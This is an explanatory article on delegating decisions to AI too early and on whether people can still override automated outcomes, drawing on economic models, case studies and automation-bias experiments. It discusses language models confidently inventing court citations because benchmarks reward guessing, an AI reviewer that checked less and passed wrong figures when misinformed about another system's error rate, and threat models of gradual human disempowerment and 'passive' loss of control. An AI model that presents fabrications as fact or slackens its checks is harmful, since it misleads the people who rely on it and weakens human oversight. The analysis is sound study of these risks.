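# Premature delegation of decisions to AI, and whether people can still override the results

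## What it means to delegate a decision and to keep the power to override it

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting its output settle all or part of that decision while a person or institution remains responsible for the result. A benefits office may let a program work out who qualifies for a payment. A judge may detain a defendant because a computed score was high, and a lawyer may file a brief that a chatbot drafted. Someone usually has the right to overrule the machine, whether the official, the judge, the lawyer or an appeals body, and that right is part of why people are comfortable delegating. How much it should reassure them depends on how often the machine is wrong and how often the people who can overrule it notice its errors and correct them.

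### Using, relying and delegating

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for search terms and then reads the cases takes suggestions but keeps the final decision. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, call this consultation. They reserve "delegation" for cases where authority passes to the system and its output stands without revision, as when the lawyer pastes the chatbot's paragraph of case law into a filing unread.

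Reliance is the broader term for acting on a system's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record, such as accepting or rejecting advice. A clerk facing a deadline may distrust the software and follow it anyway. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites Lee and See's definition, under which reliance is "appropriate" when trust matches what the system can do. Experimenters usually measure this by whether people accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones.

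In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. When courts and government offices delegate to AI, only the authority really moves. A bar association cannot discipline a chatbot, for example, so the person who has stopped deciding still answers for the decision. This gap between authority and accountability widens when the system acts as well as advises. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguishes an AI agent that plans and carries out a whole task from an adviser. Such an agent may leave no single output for anyone to check in advance.

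Staff can also delegate decisions without anyone choosing to. This happens when an official signs every decision but accepts the system's output mainly because the system produced it, so the process works much as it would without the official. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, calls this "quasi-automation" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

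Delegating a decision to an AI system is premature until the system is reliable enough, and people can catch and reverse its errors well enough, to justify it. Tomašev and colleagues list properties of a task that affect how much oversight it needs, including criticality (how bad a failure would be), verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility (whether someone can undo the effects). A mediocre program that drafts emails does little harm if the sender reads them first, since reading is quick and an unsent draft commits the sender to nothing. Letting a far more accurate program stop disability payments may still be premature if claimants cannot find out why it ruled against them and their rent is due before the appeal. An agency can also delegate too late, because people make errors too. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government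 algorithms*, criticizes how governments use these systems but cites evidence that algorithms make some policy-relevant predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants do.

It is hard to judge how reliable an AI system is, especially when it does many jobs. Biswas and colleagues gave 240 people a simulated AI assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and fixed its accuracy separately for each task. For every 10 points of extra confidence participants had in the assistant at the end of one task, they began the next 3 to 4 points more confident. Within a task they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at roughly half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Those beliefs were the main influence on whether they accepted the output. The assistant's answers were scripted and participants made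 a single choice to accept or decline each one, so the effect may not be the same size in a law office. Still, a lawyer who has used a chatbot to tidy prose for months may trust its case citations too, though that experience is little evidence of their accuracy.

### Two kinds of system

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text and generates new text that fits them. It can draft a contract or summarise a judgment. It can also hallucinate, which means presenting invented content as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

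Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to how developers train and test models. In the initial stage of training, a model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text. They prove that generating only valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones. Leaving aside some correction terms, a model's rate of generated errors is at least twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misclassify an even mix of the two. Models master spelling because it follows patterns, but they classify poorly where the text has no pattern, as with birthdays, and so they also generate errors there. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has just finished this stage should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

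Most benchmarks reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining would score better. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks rescored so that they stop penalising uncertainty.

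None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and further training and access to search reduce the rate. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that even leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates. Case citations seem to be among the facts most at risk, because they follow a regular format but their content is nearly arbitrary.

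The other kind of system applies fixed rules or computes a score. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, makes clear that such a system need not involve AI. A rule might stop a payment whenever recorded income passes a threshold. A predictive system turns a person's record into a risk score, which estimates how likely some event is, such as a defendant failing to appear in court. The ICO's examples are a hospital program that sorts arriving patients by urgency and an insurer that uses drivers' social media posts to infer how safely they drive, then sets their premiums accordingly. When no person acts between the application and the decision letter, the process is end-to-end automation.

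These systems go wrong differently from language models, which affects who can catch their errors. If a language model invents a court case, anyone can find that out in minutes by searching for it. A risk score cannot be checked this way because it predicts something that has not happened, and if the judge detains the defendant, nobody will ever learn whether they would have come to court. A rule can run exactly as written and still give the wrong answer because it misstates the law or the data are out of date. The same error then affects everyone with a similar record, and the ICO warns that such errors can scale quickly.

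### Three levels of override

An override is a human act that rejects, changes or reverses an automated outcome. It can apply to a single case, as when a caseworker, or later a tribunal, restores one claimant's payment. It can apply to the whole system, as when the agency switches the program off, corrects the rule or reopens every decision the rule affected. It can also apply to policy, as when a legislature, minister or court decides whether programs should make such decisions at all.

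An expert group advising the European Commission made nearly the same distinctions in 2019. *Human Agency and Oversight* sets out the group's terms. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision, a human on the loop intervenes in the system's design and monitors its operation, and a human in command decides whether, when and how to use it. The group thought intervention in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable. "Human in the loop" now commonly means, more narrowly, that a person must approve an output before it takes effect.

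People who can override decisions at one level may have no power to do so at another. For example, caseworkers who can correct any file usually cannot change the rule that keeps producing the same mistake. In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

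Green would rely mainly on policy. Under the "institutional oversight" that Green proposes, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, show evidence that any planned human checks work, and win public approval before adopting it. Power at the policy level may also be the hardest to regain, because an agency that has let its experienced caseworkers go cannot simply return to deciding by hand. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment is that many separate acts of delegation add up to a lasting loss of human influence over institutions. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar prospect as "passive" loss of control.

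### Formal and effective override

A formal override is the right on paper to overrule an automated outcome, and many laws now require one in some form. An effective override is the ability to notice a wrong outcome and change it in time. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's public employment offices sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could change the category, so they had a formal override, but not a very effective one. According to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

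Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. In practice, people who review automated decisions need information, skill, time, authority and freedom from penalty.

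A reviewer who sees only a score has nothing to compare it with, so the reviewer also needs the underlying record. The reviewer needs skill too, because a radiologist can see an error in a scan that a clerk would miss. That skill fades when a machine does the work, and this loss, called deskilling, removes the knowledge that review depends on. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that employers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet still ask the operator to monitor whether it is working. Even a skilled reviewer can fail because of time pressure or automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag.

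A reviewer's authority to override a system must work in practice. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that routinely disregards the reviewer's objections. The risk of blame is a less obvious obstacle. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the machine bears the blame alone, whereas one who wrongly follows it shares the blame with others, and the EDPS notes that operators may hold back for this reason. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even having to file a report after each override may discourage people from overriding, although having to justify a decision can also make them more attentive.

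A signature is weak evidence that these conditions hold. Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that someone who understands nothing about an output can still satisfy a checkpoint that requires only approval or rejection. Lumbroso proposes recording, with each consequential choice, the condition that would have reversed it, so that a third party can test that condition. A benefits reviewer might write, "Refused because savings exceed the limit; would have allowed it had the second account belonged to the claimant's mother." Agreement rates are also hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, but either a good tool or inattentive officers could produce that rate.

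### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency makes 10,000 automated decisions, a human reviewer looks at every one, and everybody has a right of appeal. The system gets 500 decisions (5%) wrong, all to the applicant's disadvantage. Reviewers catch 200 of these errors (40%), so 300 wrong decisions go out. Of the people who receive them, 30 (10%) appeal and 24 of those (80%) succeed, which leaves 276 errors uncorrected.

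In general, the number of errors that stand is

N × e × (1 − c) × (1 − a × w),

where N is the number of decisions, e the system's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch, a the share of wronged people who appeal and w the share of their appeals that succeed. One way to compare the rates is to ask how far each would have to move, alone, to halve the total from 276 to 138.

| Rate | In the example | Needed to halve the errors that stand |
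|---|---|---|
| System's error rate | 5% | 2.5% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 40% | 70% |
| Wronged people who appeal | 10% | 67.5% |
| Appeals that succeed | 80% | Impossible: 270 stand even at 100% |

The system's own error rate and the reviewers' catch rate matter most. Once the system is running, the catch rate is the strongest check on individual decisions, because it applies to all 500 errors, while appeals can correct only the few that their victims contest. The success rate of appeals matters least, although "80% of appeals succeed" sounds like proof of a working safeguard. Expecting two-thirds of wronged people to appeal is also unrealistic. Green points out that a right to human review after the fact puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, and that many of them lack the means or knowledge to use that right.

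The example favors the reviewers by assuming that they never reverse a correct decision. If they wrongly reversed just 2% of the 9,500 correct ones, they would add 190 errors and nearly cancel the 200 they caught. Green reads the evidence as showing that people often override algorithms for the worse, so a high override rate is no better a sign than a low one.

This arithmetic covers overrides of single cases. If the 500 errors share a cause, such as an out-of-date income file, one successful appeal could lead the agency to the fault, and it could then reopen every decision that used the file, including the 276. The agency would need someone with power over the system as well as the case, and someone whose job is to ask why the appeal succeeded. If the errors are unrelated fabrications by a language model, there may be no faulty rule to correct, and people have to find the errors one at a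 time.

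## Models of why people and institutions delegate too early

Finding a machine's errors takes hours of work, and whoever pays for that work often gets little of the benefit. Economists model such situations by assuming that people weigh their own costs and benefits, then working out what those people would do. The models show how a sensible person can leave a machine's output unchecked without being lazy or dazzled by technology, and they make testable predictions.

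### The cost of checking

Suppose a chatbot has drafted a brief with 20 citations (all figures here are illustrative). Looking up the cited cases takes a lawyer two hours at $300 an hour, or $600. The brief has a 10% chance of containing a fake citation. If it does, there is a 30% chance that someone notices and the lawyer has to pay a $5,000 penalty. Skipping the check costs the lawyer 0.10 × 0.30 × $5,000 = $150 on average, which is $450 less than checking. Checking would be the less expensive option only if the penalty exceeded $20,000, because $600 ÷ (0.10 × 0.30) = $20,000.

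Better detection would not be enough, because even if courts caught every fake, the expected penalty would be only $500. Making the check faster works better. If software linked each citation to the text of the case and the lawyer could check all 20 in under half an hour, checking would be worthwhile at the existing penalty. A more accurate chatbot weakens the incentive to check. If the chance of a fake were 2%, the penalty needed to make checking worthwhile would rise to $100,000.

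Most of the harm falls on other people. The opposing lawyer searches for cases that do not exist, the judge holds a hearing about them, and the client's argument loses its support. If this harm comes to $8,000 per bad brief, a $600 check of the brief prevents $800 of harm to others on average, so it is worth doing, but the lawyer has no financial reason to do it. A lawyer who charges by the hour may be able to bill the client for the check, while one on a fixed fee pays for it.

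The model therefore predicts more fake citations in fixed-fee work, and fewer where penalties are high or checking is quick. Courts have begun to sanction lawyers for fake citations, which gives a way to test the model. If fakes stay just as common after penalties rise steeply, and detection and the chatbots haven't changed, lawyers are probably not making this calculation. They may not know that chatbots invent cases, or may think the chance is far below 10%.

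Lawyers can also partly check a draft. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each additional minute is less likely to find an error than the one before. Checking is worthwhile only if the system's error rate is above κ/(c − R), where κ is the average time needed to find an existing error, c is the loss from missing it and R is the time needed to repair it, all measured in minutes. If κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. Workers who know the true error rate check until about 0.85% of their finished drafts contain an error, whatever the initial rate above that threshold. A better system therefore saves them time but doesn't make their finished work more accurate until its error rate falls to the threshold and they stop checking.

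Lijo's c counts all the time lost to a missed error, no matter who loses it. A worker who loses only 60 of those 600 minutes has a threshold of 5/50, or 10%, and will not check a system that is wrong one time in eleven. Misplaced trust has a similar effect. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the system errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, so the result is little direct evidence about people. When told that the drafting system erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of 9 figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. It also tended to check everything or nothing, whereas the model implies a gradual change.

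*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives abrupt changes of this kind for human workers. In its model, a worker chooses how much to delegate and how hard to verify. At any given level of verification, each extra bit of delegation brings the same gain or loss, so the worker does best to delegate everything or nothing, and a slight change in skill or in the AI can flip the choice. The worker's and employer's interests can also conflict. In the paper's illustrative settings, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If the worker is poor at spotting errors and the task takes 2.5 units of effort, delegating it unchecked leaves the worker 1.1 units better off and the employer 1.85 units worse off. If the model is right, individual workers should switch suddenly from careful to careless use, so a gradual shift would be evidence against it.

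### Formal and real authority

An organisation can hire someone to check, but checking takes that person effort too. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyses this problem for managers and subordinates. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A board with the right to reject any plan has formal authority, but if it approves whatever the executives bring because it knows too little to object, the executives have the real authority.

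In their model a principal, such as a manager, holds formal authority over an agent, who proposes projects. The principal's best project is worth B to the principal. The agent's favourite is worth αB on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests match. The agent learns which projects are good with probability e. The principal can learn this independently with probability E, at a cost g(E) that climbs ever more steeply as E rises. An informed principal picks the best project. An uninformed one approves the agent's proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse. The principal's expected payoff is

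EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

A little more effort raises the chance of getting B instead of eαB, so its benefit is (1 − αe)B per unit of E. Its cost is g′(E), the slope of the cost curve. The principal stops where the two are equal:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E).

The more the principal can trust the agent, the less the principal investigates.

The same condition can describe a person reviewing a machine. Suppose the machine always makes a recommendation (e = 1), α is the chance that it is right, and checking costs BE²/2, which has slope BE. Then E = 1 − α. When the machine is right 50% of the time, the reviewer catches 50% of its errors, and when it is right 95% of the time, the reviewer catches 5%. The rate of uncaught errors is the machine's error rate times the share the reviewer misses, or α(1 − α). It falls from 25% of all decisions to 4.75%, even though the reviewer has almost stopped reviewing.

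That improvement depends on how expensive checking is. The last two columns of the table assume that it costs a fifth as much.

| Machine is right | Errors caught | Uncaught errors, as a share of decisions | Errors caught, cheap checking | Uncaught errors, cheap checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 50% | 5% |
| 95% | 5% | 4.75% | 25% | 3.75% |

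When checking takes little effort, replacing a machine that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time makes the final decisions worse, because the reviewer used to catch every error and now catches half of them. Citations may be close to this easy to check, but risk scores are not.

In the adaptation, α represents a rate of mistakes instead of a conflict of aims. The adaptation assumes that a reviewer who checks a case always finds the right answer, knows how reliable the machine is, and personally loses exactly B when a wrong decision goes out. Real reviewers misjudge reliability. A benefits officer also loses far less from a wrong refusal than the claimant does, which would reduce effort further. Scaling the cost of checking by B also hides an effect found in the original model, where reviewers check more when more is at stake.

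Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a principal who supervises m agents. Effort spent on one agent leaves less for the others, and the condition becomes (1 − αe)B = g′(mE). With the same illustrative cost curve, E = (1 − α)/m, so a reviewer watching ten machines that are each right 90% of the time would catch 1% of their errors. In a related example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an agency's harmful approvals rise by half if AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate.

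Aghion and Tirole argue that a company can gain from having overloaded supervisors, because subordinates who expect to be left alone put more work into their proposals. A program does not try harder when its supervisor is busy, so this argument for light supervision does not apply to AI.

A system can also gain real authority by choosing what the reviewer sees. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them. Managers who approve one of three options proposed by the AI have not considered the options it left out.

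*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which paying reviewers to stay alert gets more expensive as the AI improves. In a simplified version, checking an item takes $5 worth of effort and the reviewer earns a bonus whenever the final answer is right. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who skips the check loses the bonus one time in ten, so the bonus must be at least $50 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be at least $500, and the employer pays it on nearly every item. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational firm may delay adoption, do without oversight, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. An employer could also plant known errors and pay reviewers for finding them, since it would then control how often there are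 errors to find.

Planting errors for reviewers to catch would also test the theory. It predicts that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the machine improves, as caseloads grow and as deadlines tighten. If the share held steady, the theory would be wrong about reviewers. Counting overrides would not be an adequate test, because even a perfectly alert reviewer would override the machine less often as it made fewer errors.

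### Why an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to ask whether a human or an AI should have the final say. The AI finds the option that is best for the organisation with probability E, and otherwise finds nothing. A human employee can also search, which takes effort, and finds their own favourite option with probability e. That option gives the organisation a fraction α of the best option's value. Whoever lacks the final say can only advise.

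If the AI decides, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, and the employee's effort satisfies

(1 − E)b = g′(e),

where b is what the employee gains from getting their own favourite. If the employee decides, the condition is

(1 − βE)b = g′(e),

where β, at most 1, is the fraction of b that the employee gets from the AI's choice. The left side is at least as large in the second case, so employees work harder when they have authority. In both cases they work less as the AI improves. Athey told Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* that an organisation might leave humans in charge, even where the AI decides better, "because that motivates them to pay attention."

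This can make a mediocre AI worse than no AI. Athey and colleagues use b = 1 and g(e) = e²/2 for illustration. With those values and α = 0.8, an employee without AI searches at full effort and the organisation gets 0.8B. If an AI that finds the best option 37.5% of the time has the final say, the employee's effort drops to 0.625 and the organisation gets 0.375B + 0.625 × 0.625 × 0.8B, or about 0.69B. The AI has to find the best option 75% of the time for the organisation to get 0.8B again.

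An organisation may therefore do best to hold back a more capable system. Under what Athey and colleagues call "unreliable AI", the AI has the final say, but the organisation deploys a weaker version than it could so that employees stay ready for the cases the AI cannot settle. Under "antagonistic AI", the employee decides, and the organisation biases the AI towards options the employee dislikes, which gives the employee a reason to find something better. Both approaches depend on employees' effort responding strongly to the AI's quality. If E is at least as high as α, the AI should always have the final say.

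In Athey and colleagues' basic model, an AI that fails finds nothing, and everyone can see that it failed. When a language model invents a court case, the lawyer sees no gap to fill. Athey and colleagues also consider an AI that sometimes recommends a worse option, but their main result concerns people who stop preparing for visible failures. Overlooking hidden failures is a different problem, closer to the one the reviewer faces in Aghion and Tirole's model.

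In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the prediction on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. The applications came from an international survey that had measured this ability, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' judgments. Each recruiter was randomly assigned a perfect algorithm, one that was right about 85% of the time, one right about 75% of the time, or no algorithm, and knew which they had. Recruiters with the 85% algorithm spent less time and effort than those with the 75% one, followed the algorithm's advice more automatically, and judged less accurately.

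The evidence for the finding on accuracy is weak. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters made the right interview decision 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with the weaker algorithm and 74.4% with the better one. The difference between the two AI groups reached statistical significance only on a measure that also counted the recruiters' confidence, and then only barely. The instructions also described the better algorithm more favorably, which may have caused some of the effect. Collins finds the results on time and effort, which the model predicts most directly, more believable.

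Collins also points out that the better algorithm would have scored 85% by itself. Recruiters who overrode it lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. For this task, the employer should take the recruiters out of the decision rather than weaken the algorithm or try to make them more attentive.

### The value of waiting

Replacing people with AI is hard to undo once they have left. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agency can replace its caseworkers with a program. It estimates a 60% chance that the program works and brings $10 million in benefits, and a 40% chance that it fails and loses $12 million because the caseworkers have gone. Adopting it now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = $1.2 million on average, so the plan passes an ordinary cost–benefit test. But a one-year pilot might reveal whether the program works, at a cost of $2 million in delayed benefits if it does.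 The agency would then adopt only a working program, and the plan would be worth 0.6 × 8 = $4.8 million on average.

The extra $3.6 million is the value of waiting, and it comes entirely from the difficulty of going back. If the agency could drop a failed program for a total loss of $2 million, adopting at once would be worth $5.2 million and the pilot would be a mistake. Adopting at once and running the pilot are worth the same when failure costs $3 million.

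A pilot has to be long enough to show what the agency needs to know, and a few impressive demonstrations are far too few. Lijo calculates that a worker whose checking threshold is 0.85% needs 352 consecutive error-free audited drafts to be 95% confident that the system's error rate is below that threshold. If a missed error cost ten times as much, the same formula would require about 3,600.

Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop the project later, but at a loss. The principal then steps in only when continuing would lose more than stopping, so smaller mistakes stand even after the principal discovers them. The loss from stopping can also grow with time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that automating entry-level work removes the practice through which juniors become experts,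 so fewer people can later check the machines.

Budgets make waiting less attractive when the person who decides does not bear the whole loss if the program fails. A minister may get credit for this year's savings and leave office before that happens. In the agency example, a decision-maker who counts less than a quarter of the $12 million loss will prefer to adopt now.

Competition makes delay more expensive. If waiting a year cost the agency more than $8 million of the $10 million benefit, the pilot would not be worth running. An agency rarely loses that much by waiting, but a company might if rivals could take its customers. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of automating a task is falling fast, while the cost of verifying the result is tied to human time. They argue that this makes it rational for each firm to deploy unverified systems, even though doing so puts others at risk.

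*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose owners pay for both AI capacity and verification. In this model, owners do not necessarily buy too little verification. When firms share a common risk, though, shifting a little spending from capacity to verification leaves everyone better off.

Deadlines affect how long an overseer chooses to investigate. Aghion and Tirole model a manager who receives a proposal worth a fraction α of the best alternative and can delay it to look for something better. If the manager does not discount the future, looking is worthwhile only when hT is greater than α/(1 − α), where h is the initial chance per day of finding the better option and T is the number of days for which the decision matters. If h is 10%, the manager investigates only decisions that matter for more than 90 days when α is 0.9, or more than ten days when α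 is 0.5. When a decision is urgent and the adviser is trusted, the manager therefore approves the proposal without investigating.

If organisations take the value of waiting into account, we would expect them to run longer pilots for systems that are harder to withdraw. If they instead adopt these systems as quickly as others, and most often before elections, at the end of budget years or after a rival's launch, pressure better explains the timing.

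### Shifting the blame

Decision-makers can also escape part of the loss by making someone else answerable for it, which reviewers can do by following the machine. Suppose that sole blame for a wrong override is twice as bad for a reviewer as a share of the blame for following a wrong output. A reviewer who cares only about blame will then override only when at least two-thirds sure that the machine is wrong, so one who is 60% sure will still follow it. If this model is right, reviewers should override more often when a manager protects those who give reasons for departing from the machine. If overrides did not increase, fear of blame was probably not what held reviewers back.

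An institution can use a human reviewer to take the blame when an automated system fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human in such a system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator is blamed for a failure they had limited power to prevent, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Managers had also kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. When a self-driving Volvo operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona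 in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever that software was driving.

Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and lawsuits and press reports blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish concludes that operators are most exposed to blame just after a sudden, well-publicised accident. These few selected cases concern how the press and public assign responsibility, and they do not show that managers adopt systems early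 because they expect someone else to be blamed. A test of that claim would compare similar agencies to see whether pilots run longer where senior officials answer personally for failures.

The same pattern may be forming around AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users. Developers tell users to double-check the output but give them few ways to do so, and users who face repeated approval requests stop reading them. The law could divide the burden differently. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model how to split liability for harm to outsiders between the user and the manufacturer, who sets the system's accuracy and price.

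### When early delegation is justified

Whether delegation is premature depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a benefits office has a six-month backlog of claims, and its caseworkers wrongly refuse 8% of eligible people. A program would decide claims the same day but wrongly refuse 10%. Every eligible claimant now goes 26 weeks without money. With the program, nine in ten would be paid at once, and if the rest then waited 26 weeks for a caseworker, the average wait would be 2.6 weeks. If the office compared only error rates, it would wait for a better program and the delays would continue.

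That calculation assumes that the people the program refuses reach a caseworker. If most never appeal, the program leaves more of them with nothing than the caseworkers did. The office could avoid much of this harm by letting the program approve claims but sending every proposed refusal to a person. The program's mistakes would then cost some public money, while a person would still make the decisions that could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

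Skipping the check can also be right. Below Lijo's threshold, checking costs more than the errors it prevents, and human reviewers may make decisions worse, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did when they overrode the better algorithm. But Dell'Acqua had test scores showing that the algorithm was right 85% of the time. An office that has never audited its program cannot know whether it is below the threshold, and if it stops checking, it also stops collecting the evidence it needs to find out.

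## Experiments on whether people follow wrong machine advice

Experimenters can plant errors in a machine's advice and count how many of the errors people catch. An agency usually cannot tell how many errors its reviewers miss, because it does not know which outputs were wrong. Experiments can therefore test whether reviewers check too little and whether anything makes them check more.

### The aviation studies

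Research on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick counted the errors students made while flying a simulated aircraft with or without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had the computer aid, which monitored the instruments, announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

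The aid did not flag 6 of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, though they could have caught the mistakes by glancing at the gauges or map. Psychologists call missing an event an error of omission and following a wrong instruction an error of commission.

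Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The table breaks down the average number of correct responses. The unaided students received no instructions, so they had no wrong ones to follow.

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88) | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid stayed silent (6) | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

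With the aid, users gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. At those rates, the aid would stop helping overall if it failed on roughly one event in five. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but in an aircraft one wrong action can outweigh many small improvements.

Students guessed on average that 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain the errors. Students who said the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the task made more errors of both kinds.

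In another experiment, Skitka tested whether people ignore contradictory evidence or never look at it. Seventy students read about an aircraft with engine trouble. The computer identified one engine as the problem, while the gauges pointed to the other. Skitka told the students how reliable each source was and varied the reliability figures over 18 choices. When students saw both sources, they generally followed the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had followed wrong instructions because they did not check the gauges. Other simulator research suggests that people sometimes look at the contradictory reading without taking it in, so showing a reviewer the evidence may not always be enough.

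### Officials, risk scores and discrimination

Public officials usually have to weigh an algorithm's output against other evidence that may also be wrong. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave Dutch participants a prediction about a teacher's performance, along with evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In three experiments, with 605 citizens, 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants, participants did not follow the algorithm significantly more than the expert.

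The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This happened whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the human expert.

Selective adherence would make human review unequal even if the algorithm were equally accurate for everyone. Suppose the algorithm wrongly refuses 100 applicants from each of two groups, and reviewers catch 40 of the errors in the first group but only 20 in the second. That leaves 60 wrong refusals in the first group and 80 in the second, a difference caused entirely by the reviewers.

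The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm while policing childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the publicity had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. They may also have been careful because they knew researchers would read their answers. Repeating the experiment years after the scandal would help show whether publicity explains the result, because its effect should have faded by then.

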